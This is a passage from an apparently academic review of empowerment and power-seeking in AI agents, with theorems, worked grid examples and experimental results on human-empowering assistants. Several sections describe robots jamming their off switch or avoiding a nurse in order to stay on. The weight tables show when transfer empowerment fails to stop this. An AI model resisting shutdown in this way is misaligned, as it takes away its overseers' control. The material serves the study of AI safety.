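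The robot's ability to predict the nurse does matter. Suppose the nurse switches it off only if it ends up in one cell, next to the pharmacy. The robot still has 13 distinguishable outcomes, 12 cells and being off, so jamming the switch would gain it nothing. It would also avoid that cell, because once off it would have zero empowerment. If the nurse switches it off in three cells, all three lead to the same outcome. The robot then has only 11 outcomes, or 3.46 bits, so jamming the switch would again increase its empowerment.

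### Power as a means to other goals

Worries about machines that resist shutdown usually concern agents whose goal is something other than survival. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't do that if it is off. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that survival, resources and similar advantages would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and many later writers group these advantages under the term "power".

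Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state $s$ as the average reward an agent could obtain from it, over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent starting in $s$ would collect if it acted optimally for $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

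Suppose a robot can move to any of $k$ rooms in one step and stay there, and the reward in each room is a random number between 0 and 1. The robot will choose the best room, whose average reward is $k/(k+1)$.

| Rooms the robot can choose from | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| 64 | 0.98 | 6 bits |

Power and empowerment both rise with the number of rooms, but extra rooms soon add little power, because the best of the first eight is probably almost as good as any of the others. Going from eight rooms to 64 raises power by about a tenth but doubles empowerment.

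The two measures also require different inputs. Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors and a fixed horizon, while power depends on the states themselves, a discount rate and a distribution of reward functions. The distribution matters a great deal, because if the only possible reward is for being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues criticize the fixed horizon because empowerment in one of their small worlds depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, however far ahead the agent looks.

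#### What the theorem proves

The main theorem concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states they settle into matter. Suppose one group of possible end states contains a copy of another group, and neither group overlaps with the remaining end states. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards to different states favor the larger group as favor the smaller one.

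For example, suppose a robot can end up in the ward, in the corridor or switched off, and the rewards for these three states are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. If there were 99 places to settle instead of two, and all the rewards differed, being off would be best in only 1% of the orders. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown when it is a state they can't leave. By the same reasoning, most reward functions give an agent in the video game Pac-Man a reason to avoid immediate death, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

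Turner and colleagues note that this result applies to optimal agents that can observe everything in a finite world, and that designers don't pick reward functions at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an extension by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent that learns a goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it also reports Turner's warning that trained systems don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them. The theorem is therefore much better evidence about goals in general than about any particular machine.

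### How far the argument reaches

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model. An agent faces a series of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. From each position, it can bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney draws the agent's preferences at random, with no bias toward any outcome, and tests four definitions of "more power".

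| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other position, and some new ones | More likely than not |
| All the lotteries of the other position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certain |
| The same set of lotteries with the outcomes relabeled, and some new ones | At least as likely as not |
| The same set with the outcomes relabeled, with room to improve in every direction | More likely than not |

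Survival usually meets the strictest of these definitions, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery available and a living agent could generally get the same one by doing nothing.

In many real choices, though, neither position is more powerful in any of these senses. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what such agents will tend to choose. Suppose four outcomes are possible. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

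If the agent can tell all four outcomes apart, empowerment does rank these positions, at 0.42 bits for the first and 0.21 bits for the second. An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore choose the first position, while the agent that wants only one outcome would choose the second. Tarsney's proof shows that examples like this are unavoidable, because empowerment gives a complete ranking. More empowerment often helps an agent achieve other goals, but agents with unknown goals can't tend to seek it in every case.

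Tarsney expects the argument to be most useful for predicting behavior when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would require giving up too much. The argument is much less useful for predicting behavior in a world where many agents limit each other's power.

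Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people and the law matter too. Thorstad argues that showing machines threaten humanity requires showing that they would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered people, and that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show this.

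In another objection, Thorstad imagines a designer replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would then favor Dreamland. If agents really would go there, designers have an easy way to remove the danger. If agents would instead recognize that one sheep is as good as another, the number of states is a poor guide to what they would do.

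Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about a real agent by rearranging its rewards. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had values that favored robbing her, but that doesn't mean they nearly did. Considering more crimes would add bad arrangements without making any of them more likely. Similarly, training may make some values far more probable than others. Tarsney accepts that actual systems may have values that make them uninterested in power, and defends only the more abstract claim about agents whose goals are unknown.

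### When power is close to the goal itself

Turner, Tarsney and their critics treat power as a means to other goals, whereas an agent that maximizes its own empowerment pursues something close to power for its own sake. It doesn't need a further goal as a reason to want options, and no goal can make it satisfied with fewer options.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of agent behave differently. One move leads to a state with a power of 3/4, which corresponds to a choice of three end states. Another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, which corresponds to a choice of two. The second move is better for two thirds of random reward functions, because the state with more power is a detour. An agent that maximises empowerment and looks far enough ahead would always take the detour, because it would have 1.58 bits of empowerment in the first state and 1 bit in the second.

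Some of Thorstad's objections are also weaker here. We don't need to guess which values training might have produced, because the designer has given the agent a formula that rewards control. A person's reluctance to rob a bank comes from other values, and an agent that maximises only its empowerment has no other values. It also wouldn't recognize that Dreamland is useless. If it could control and perceive 64 different sheep, Dreamland would give it 6 bits of empowerment, more than many useful places would.

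Such an agent has no particular interest in governing people or owning property, and it could spend its time at the switch with 64 settings. But it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to take the switch away.

### One agent's gain and another's loss

Whether an agent's drive for control harms others depends partly on whether control is scarce. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Once the friends want different things and stop deferring, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else can prevent it.

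Capdepuy studied the same question for empowerment by treating two agents as senders who share a channel. The staircase light is a simple case. If the agent at one switch flips it at random, unseen by the agent at the other, the second agent loses its 1 bit of empowerment. The light can carry only 1 bit at a time, so if the agents take turns, each gets half a bit per step on average. If each agent had its own lamp, both could have a full bit.

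According to Salge and colleagues, Capdepuy found conflicts of this kind, where one agent can gain only at the other's expense, but also cases where agents that pursue only their own empowerment all end up with a lot of it. In other cases, their strategies settle into something like a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. Nobody had fully worked out which situations lead to which result.

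Selfish agents may also seek each other out. Capdepuy simulated groups of agents whose sensors measured only how many other agents were in each direction. In empty space every reading was the same, so an agent needed others nearby to perceive any effect of its movements, but in a dense crowd it couldn't move. When the agents evolved to maximize their own empowerment, they arranged themselves into complex structures between these extremes. *Perception-action loops of multiple agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) reports that agents driven by measures of this kind can begin to coordinate spontaneously, but only under some conditions.

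*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the calculation to larger groups. Each agent treats its own actions as a signal and everyone else's as noise, and an algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium between them. For example, if an agent's signal in a single Gaussian channel is three times as strong as the background noise, its capacity is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+3) = 1$ bit. If the other agents add interference twice as strong as the background noise, the total noise triples and the capacity falls to half a bit, so the agent would regain half a bit if the others kept still.

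Such an agent has a reason to restrain its neighbors even without any ill will toward them. But it may also lose empowerment by removing them. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could close off an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. The agents in Capdepuy's crowds needed each other in this way. Which effect is stronger depends on what the agent can sense and how predictable its neighbors are.

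### Can designers contain the drive?

One reply is that real robots have short horizons and narrow sensors. A robot that looks two steps ahead won't plan to disable a switch on another floor or gain influence over a hospital's budget. This protects against long-term schemes, but less so against a robot disabling a switch within reach. Shutdown still reduces empowerment when sensors are narrow, because even a robot that senses only its position loses all control over that position when it is off. A short horizon also doesn't rule out elaborate results. The agent in the block world bridged a stream of lava without planning to, since each step increased its empowerment.

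Salge and Polani reply that self-preservation should be secondary to the robot's main mission, and they expressly exclude robots designed as self-preserving life forms. But Leu and colleagues' robot had a main task and still avoided the passage that led to the person. A designer could go further and let empowerment decide only between actions that do the job equally well. Even then, if two equally quick routes lead to the ward and a nurse with access to the off switch stands on one of them, the robot will take the other. The main task may also give the robot another reason to stay switched on, as the coffee example shows.

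A designer can also include other agents' empowerment in the formula. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes computer game characters that maximise their own empowerment while either maximising or minimising another agent's. The designer makes a character a companion or an adversary by choosing the sign of the other agent's empowerment in the formula.

The character's own empowerment remains in the formula either way. In a game that Salge and Polani discuss, enemies threatened both a companion character and the human player. The companion saved itself first, while the player took minor damage, and then dealt with the enemies. Salge and Polani defend this order because keeping a companion may be worth a small loss of health. The same trade-off applies to an off switch. If a robot has 3.70 bits of empowerment and weights its own empowerment and a person's equally, it will accept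 shutdown only when this gives the person more than 3.70 additional bits.

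## Agents that maximise a person's empowerment

A robot that gives its own empowerment the same weight as a person's may still resist being switched off. A designer could instead have it put the person's empowerment first. Salge and Polani developed this idea in 2017 as a replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Asimov's robots may not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey people unless that would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless that would break the other rules.

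Salge and Polani agree with the intentions behind these laws but doubt that engineers can implement laws written in words. A robot has no concept of harm, and its senses differ so much from a person's that it may never understand the word as people do. People also disagree about what harm means, and lawyers have argued for decades over single sentences of the US constitution. Salge and Polani therefore replace each law with a channel capacity, which a robot can calculate without understanding language.

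| Quantity | Input of the channel | Output of the channel | Law it roughly replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's actions | The person's senses | Protect people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions | The robot's sensors | Obey people |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's sensors | Protect yourself |

The two quantities that involve a person are

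$$\mathfrak{E}_H(r) = \max_{p(a^H)} I(A^H; S^H \mid r), \qquad \mathfrak{E}_{H\to R}(r) = \max_{p(a^H)} I(A^H; S^R \mid r)$$

Here $A^H$ is the person's sequence of actions, $S^H$ and $S^R$ are the later sensor states of the person and the robot, and $r$ is the state of the world, including the robot's position. The formulas are computed over the actions the person could take, but the robot uses them to choose its own actions. It looks for an action that leads to a state $r$ in which the person has more influence.

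### Clearing a person's way

In Salge and Polani's simulation of human empowerment, a person can't cross a laser beam, but a robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. When the person stands near the laser, human empowerment is highest if the robot is in the beam, because the person can then walk past.

In the grid world, a person in the middle of a long corridor can reach five cells in two steps, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. If a laser bars the next cell on one side, only three cells remain, or 1.58 bits. The robot raises the person's empowerment by 0.74 bits if it steps into the beam. If the person is ten cells from the laser, blocking it doesn't change which cells they can reach in two steps, so the robot has no reason to block it. Salge and Polani found the same dependence on distance in their simulation.

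Human empowerment was low when the robot stood right next to the person, because its body blocked some of the person's movements, so the robot also had a reason to stay out of the way. The robot had no rule for blocking lasers or keeping its distance.

This approach treats harm as a loss of options. A broken leg counts as harm because the patient can no longer walk, but a painful injection doesn't if the patient can still do everything they could before. Pain counts only if the designer models the patient as less able to act when in pain.

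### Staying where a person can affect it

When the robot was far from the person in the laser simulation, its exact position had no effect on human empowerment. A robot that maximized only human empowerment could therefore wander off and become useless. Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment to keep the robot where the person can influence it.

Salge and Polani tested this in the simulated room where a safety mechanism turns the robot off near a person. Transfer empowerment was slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because the person could stop the robot by stepping toward it or leave it running by stepping away. A robot that maximizes its own empowerment avoids this ring. They explain that control over the robot's position is limited, so the robot loses whatever control the person gains there.

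The robot doesn't have to be physically close to the person. In another simulation, it copied the person's movements whenever it had a direct line of sight. Transfer empowerment was highest in distant places where the robot could see the person without being close enough to shut down. On the open grid, a person who can move in four directions or stay put would have 2.32 bits of influence over the position of a robot that copies each move, and none over one that ignores them. Salge and Polani call this operational proximity, meaning that one agent is in a position to affect what another perceives. They built the copying into the simulation, so the calculation determined only where the robot should stand, not whether it should copy.

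Transfer empowerment is higher when the robot reacts consistently to the person, whichever reaction follows each action. A robot that always moved in the opposite direction from the person would also give them 2.32 bits. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn such regularities and use their own movements as simple gestures to direct the robot. A patient user could learn to control a robot that reliably does the opposite of what it is told, but that robot would not be obedient in the ordinary sense.

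The capacity could instead be measured from the robot's actions to the person's senses, which would also keep the two together. One reason Salge and Polani usually prefer the human-to-robot direction is that the robot can make its own reactions more reliable. A person can affect the robot's sensors through those reactions, as well as by changing the world directly. In the opposite direction, the person's reactions would have to become more reliable, and people shouldn't have to adapt their behavior to improve a robot's score.

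Robot-to-human empowerment also rewards a robot for taking control away from the person. For example, a robot that held a screen in front of someone's face and chose which of 16 pictures to show would have 4 bits of influence over what they saw.

### A companion in a computer game

A year earlier, *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) had combined three quantities in a game character that accompanies a human player. The player has to cross rooms and corridors while enemies shoot at both of them. Designers usually write rules for such companions by hand, and the rules fail in situations the designers didn't foresee.

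The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

$$\alpha_P\,\mathfrak{E}_P + \alpha_T\,\mathfrak{E}_T + \alpha_C\,\mathfrak{E}_C$$

where $\mathfrak{E}_P$ is the player's empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}_C$ is the companion's own, and $\mathfrak{E}_T$ is transfer empowerment. The weights were 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion, and the horizon was two actions. Transfer empowerment ran from the companion to the player here, the direction that Salge and Polani later advised against.

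The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player whenever the player's empowerment had a positive weight, regardless of the other weights. With a weight of zero, whether the player survived would not have affected the companion's choice, because its sensors did not register the player's health.

Whether the companion followed the player depended more on the weights. A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would not follow the player into a corridor, because the walls left it few places to go. It did follow when transfer empowerment had a weight of at least 0.3. For the grid robot, moving from open ground into a long corridor lowers its two-step empowerment from 3.70 to 2.32 bits. With the weights from the game, it would follow the player in only if doing so increased transfer empowerment by more than 0.92 bits, assuming that the player's own empowerment stayed the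 same. Beside the player, the companion preferred diagonal positions, where it was close but did not block the player's moves.

Guckelsberger and colleagues had to make two changes to the basic formula. The companion looked only two actions ahead, so it ignored injuries that would not kill the player within that time. In most games, a character with one health point left moves and shoots as well as a healthy one, so its empowerment stays the same until it dies. The researchers made each action of an injured character fail in the companion's calculations with a probability that rose as the character's health fell. On open ground, a character with five one-step options would have 2.32 bits of empowerment at full health and 1 bit at half health. With this change, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death.

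The other change was the trust assumption, which stopped the companion from fleeing the player's line of fire. The companion disregarded any player action that was likely to reduce the companion's empowerment from above zero to zero. It still considered what enemies might do, as well as player actions that carried only a small risk of killing it. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behavior. The companion can't derive such an assumption from empowerment, so the designer has to decide whom the companion should trust.

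When enemies threatened both characters, the companion saved itself first only if the player could survive a hit. If the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. A strict rule that always put the player first would not have distinguished these cases. But this evidence is qualitative, as the researchers only described what the companion did in a few situations they had designed. They did not test whether people enjoyed playing with it or did better in the game.

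### How much each quantity should count

Guckelsberger and colleagues chose the weights in the game by trial and error, and warn that the same weights might not work in another game. The hospital robot shows why the weights matter. Suppose it is on open ground near the nurse who presses its off switch one time in five, and the nurse can influence it only through the switch. Transfer empowerment is then 1 bit if the switch works, because the nurse can decide whether the robot stays on, and zero if the switch is jammed.

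| | Robot empowerment | Transfer empowerment | Sum with equal weights | Sum with transfer at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch works | 2.96 bits | 1 bit | 3.96 | 3.46 |
| Switch jammed | 3.70 bits | 0 bits | 3.70 | 3.70 |

The robot leaves the switch alone when transfer empowerment and its own empowerment have equal weight, but jams the switch when transfer empowerment has half the weight of its own. Transfer empowerment can therefore lead a robot to accept human control, but whether it does depends on the weight the designer chooses.

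Asimov's laws suggest a strict ranking, in which the robot considers obedience and its own survival only when its options affect human empowerment equally. Salge and Polani reject this because almost any action changes human empowerment slightly, so obedience and survival would hardly ever matter. They imagine a robot that can either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Under a strict ranking, the robot would avoid the scratch, and people would be left with no robots to help them.

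Salge and Polani propose calculating human empowerment over a longer period. Destroying all robots would greatly reduce what people could do later, so a long enough calculation would include that loss. They conjecture that the other two quantities are short-term stand-ins for long-term human empowerment. A robot that looked far ahead would keep itself in working order and respond to people because both would help people later, and the size of these benefits would determine the trade-off.

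No simulation has tested this conjecture, and it depends on long horizons, over which empowerment is hardest to calculate. A very long horizon can also give most situations about the same empowerment. Long horizons would not solve the off-switch problem either, since a robot that expected to be useful for years would have a reason to stay on when a nurse wanted it off.

Salge and Polani say that their proposal is not a complete account of ethical behavior for robots. They add that the robot has to recognize people and model what they can do and perceive. These models determine which of a person's abilities the robot will protect. Suppose the hospital robot models sleeping patients as unable to act or perceive. Their empowerment over the next few minutes is then zero, so the robot can increase it by waking them. To prevent this, the designer would have to include the effects of tiredness in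 the model and extend the horizon to the next day, or have the robot assume that a sleeping patient could act at any time.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues turned human empowerment into a method for training assistants and compared it with inferring a person's goal. In their example, a robot operates four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal opens door B by mistake, while a robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A closed because the person can't fit through it, and door D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

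The first experiment in Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), *AvE*, used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The person headed straight for a goal, and a robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. In the empowerment version, the robot sampled 1,000 possible futures and counted the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. In the inference version, it had a list of candidate goals and updated their probabilities after each of the person's moves. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

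| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

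Inference worked best when the list was short and correct. It failed when the robot put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no new information, so nothing changed until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. Real people would probably point or complain, so the experiment likely exaggerates how badly inference does, though the robot that maximized empowerment didn't need such feedback.

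#### A test with people

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player when it rated their input much worse than the best alternative. The copilot received a reward for landing at the right place but couldn't observe the location. One version also received a small bonus for empowerment, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a reward rather than a replacement.

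Calculating empowerment would have taken too long while people were playing, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random courses from each state and measured the variance of the final positions. Variance is a rough substitute for empowerment. An agent that can reach only two points, 5 meters to the left and right, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. An agent that can reach five points at 1-meter intervals has more empowerment, 2.32 bits, but a variance of only 2. The bonus also did not separate the player's control from the copilot's, because both steered the same spacecraft.

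Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus. The second copilot kept the spacecraft slow and stable, which made it easier to steer. Players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also gave it a higher average rating for control, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

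When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing is the goal of the game, but it reduces empowerment because a spacecraft that has landed can reach fewer places than one in the air.

#### Giving other agents more choice

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) trained helpers to increase the number of states another agent can reach, a measure related to empowerment. If a closed door confines an agent to six cells and opening it would add eight more, the helper is rewarded for opening the door, even if it doesn't know what the other agent is looking for.

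The helpers' tasks included opening a door, making way in a dead end, foraging for food and playing tag. They did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. But a helper that looked only a short way ahead could block the agent it was supposed to help.

### Learning from what a person does

Sampling random courses works poorly in complex worlds, because most random actions lead nowhere interesting. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore used effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does instead of everything they could do. Their assistant maximizes

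$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A_t^H; S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, and $S^+$ is the state at a random later time. The discount $\gamma$ determines how far ahead this tends to be. Because the formula adds up influence over time, the assistant has a reason to prepare situations in which the person will have more influence later.

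The assistant estimates this influence with the contrastive method that Song and colleagues later applied to language model agents. It then uses the estimate as the reward for an ordinary learning algorithm, so neither a person nor a program has to specify what the person wants.

Myers and colleagues also prove a connection to what people want. If $J$ is the person's average reward over many possible goals, then for a sufficiently long horizon

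$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses the better action and $e$ is about 2.72. Increasing effective empowerment raises the minimum reward that the person can expect. Song and colleagues later adapted this theorem, including its assumption of uniformly random rewards. The proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. It doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help with the goals people are most likely to have.

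The first test was a harder version of the block grid. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test used the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitated human players took the place of the person. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

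| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot. It did this even though a different pot was almost full, because following its partner's choice increased the effect of that choice.

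Reward inference did no better than random help in one kitchen, hardly better in another and much worse in the third. The comparison is therefore good evidence against this implementation but weaker evidence against inferring goals in general. Myers and colleagues didn't test the assistant with real people. They also note that it needs to observe a person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game, and that it learns by trial and error.

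### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Many of the same researchers then applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the common complaint that a code suggestion begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption about what the programmer wants, so the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. A program that asked about every uncertain point would avoid this but interrupt the work.

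Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and looks at the text that follows. A language model estimates the probability of each successive token, a short piece of text. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold:

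$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\hat\pi$ is the language model's estimate, and $\eta$ sets the threshold at $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. The combined probability is 0.92 after three tokens and 0.55 after four. With $\eta = 0.32$, the threshold is 0.80, so the suggestion ends after the third token and the programmer chooses the fourth.

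A choice can't carry more information about the future than it contains, so the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text is at most the entropy of that token. A token that is easy to predict has low entropy, so the programmer has little effective empowerment while typing it, and the assistant may as well type it for them.

Text that is hard to predict doesn't always affect what the program does. A variable's name may be one example, but the method would still leave it to the programmer, just as it leaves the choice of algorithm. The method also never calculates how much influence the programmer has after accepting a suggestion. It relies on the assumption that removing predictable typing brings the programmer to important choices sooner.

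Training the assistant required no ratings from people. It used 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution. A language model wrote these solutions, which stood in for human-written text.

#### Simulated programmers

For the first test, Ellis and colleagues used a larger language model as the programmer. In each round, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds on each of 554 competition problems. The table shows the share of problems solved when Llama-3.3-70B was the programmer. The last two columns give results for assistants trained to suggest exactly 20 tokens and for assistants with no extra training.

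| Assistant model | Empower | Trained on 20 tokens | No extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

Ellis and colleagues report an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained in the ordinary way. This figure fits the first row, where ordinary training had made the model worse. In the second row, the improvement is 31%, and untrained Qwen3-8B limited to ten tokens scored 19.8%, within the margin of error of Empower's score. When a different model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer, Empower solved 17% to 18% of the problems with each assistant, while none of the alternatives solved more than about 10%. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends heavily on the models.

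#### Real programmers

Eighteen people took part in the second test. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
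| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference and the differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but chance could explain that result.

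People may have liked Empower because it stopped at the right places, or only because it interrupted them less. Comparing it with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions but stopped at random would distinguish these explanations. The simulated tests included an assistant trained on suggestions of random length, which did worse than Empower, but the study with people did not include one.

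This study also used a much looser threshold. Participants in a pilot had preferred $\eta = 4$, which lets a suggestion continue until its combined probability falls to about 6%, compared with 80% in the simulations. They were apparently happy for the assistant to make some guesses. The method doesn't determine how many guesses to allow, so the designer has to ask users.

### What this gains over inferring a reward

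The usual alternative is an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the robot has to infer what to help with from the person's behavior. If the robot's list of possible goals is wrong, or the person acts less rationally than it assumes, it may help with something the person doesn't want.

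A robot that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't need a list of their possible goals, so it can help people who haven't decided what they want or who change their minds. It also tends to let people finish the task themselves. Du and colleagues imagine someone in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot that has inferred the person's destination could pick the person up and carry them there, while one that maximises their empowerment would clear the hallway and let them walk.

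Designers who use empowerment still make an assumption about what people want, namely that everyone wants influence over what they will perceive. This is often a better guess than any particular goal. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, in which empowerment stands in for the person's reward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a different measure of human power, because channel capacity leaves out whether people can attain their goals and how to balance several people's interests.

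When a robot has good evidence of someone's goal, ignoring it wastes time. In Du and colleagues' grid, a correct list of goals saved the person in the center 2.2 steps, but a list without the true goal left them stuck in 45% of trials. If each failure counts as the full 1,000 steps, inferring the goal is worth the risk only when the chance of a wrong list is below about one in 200. If the person could tell the robot to move a block after ten steps, a wrong guess would do little harm, and inference would usually be the better choice. Du and colleagues suggest combining inference with empowerment, since a robot that switched to empowerment after blocking the goal would move the block away.

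## Where human-empowerment objectives fail, and what is proposed instead

A robot that maximizes a person's empowerment can help without knowing what the person wants. But because it ignores what they want, it may give them control over things they have no use for, or protect options they would rather give up. It may also take control away from other people.

### Control over the wrong things

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where useless control scores higher than real help. A robot decides which of two sets of controls will respond to a person, who then acts for three steps. The first set is seven switches that affect only their own positions. The second can bring about any of four outcomes, one of which the person wants.

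With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches at each step or leave them all alone. Eight choices over three steps give $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. With the second set, the person can bring about one of the four outcomes at the first, second or third step, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes human empowerment therefore turns on the board, and the person can't reach any of their four possible goals.

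These figures count whole histories, whereas standard empowerment counts only what the person senses at the end, but the robot makes the same choice under both measures. After three steps, the board can be in 64 arrangements (6 bits), while the useful controls can have produced only five results (2.32 bits), and the gap widens when the robot looks further ahead.

The board is contrived, but most environments also contain many details that a person could change but doesn't care about. The assistants built by Du and colleagues and by Myers and colleagues did well in small environments where most of what a person could affect, such as their own position, was something they might care about.

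### What attaining goals guarantees

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the failure with a quantity they call goal revelation. It measures how many bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Let $G$ be the goal, one of $N$ equally likely candidates, $A$ the person's actions and $\xi$ the history of states that results. Then

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}$$

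The second term is goal revelation, the third is the directed information from the person's actions to the history, and the last is empowerment.

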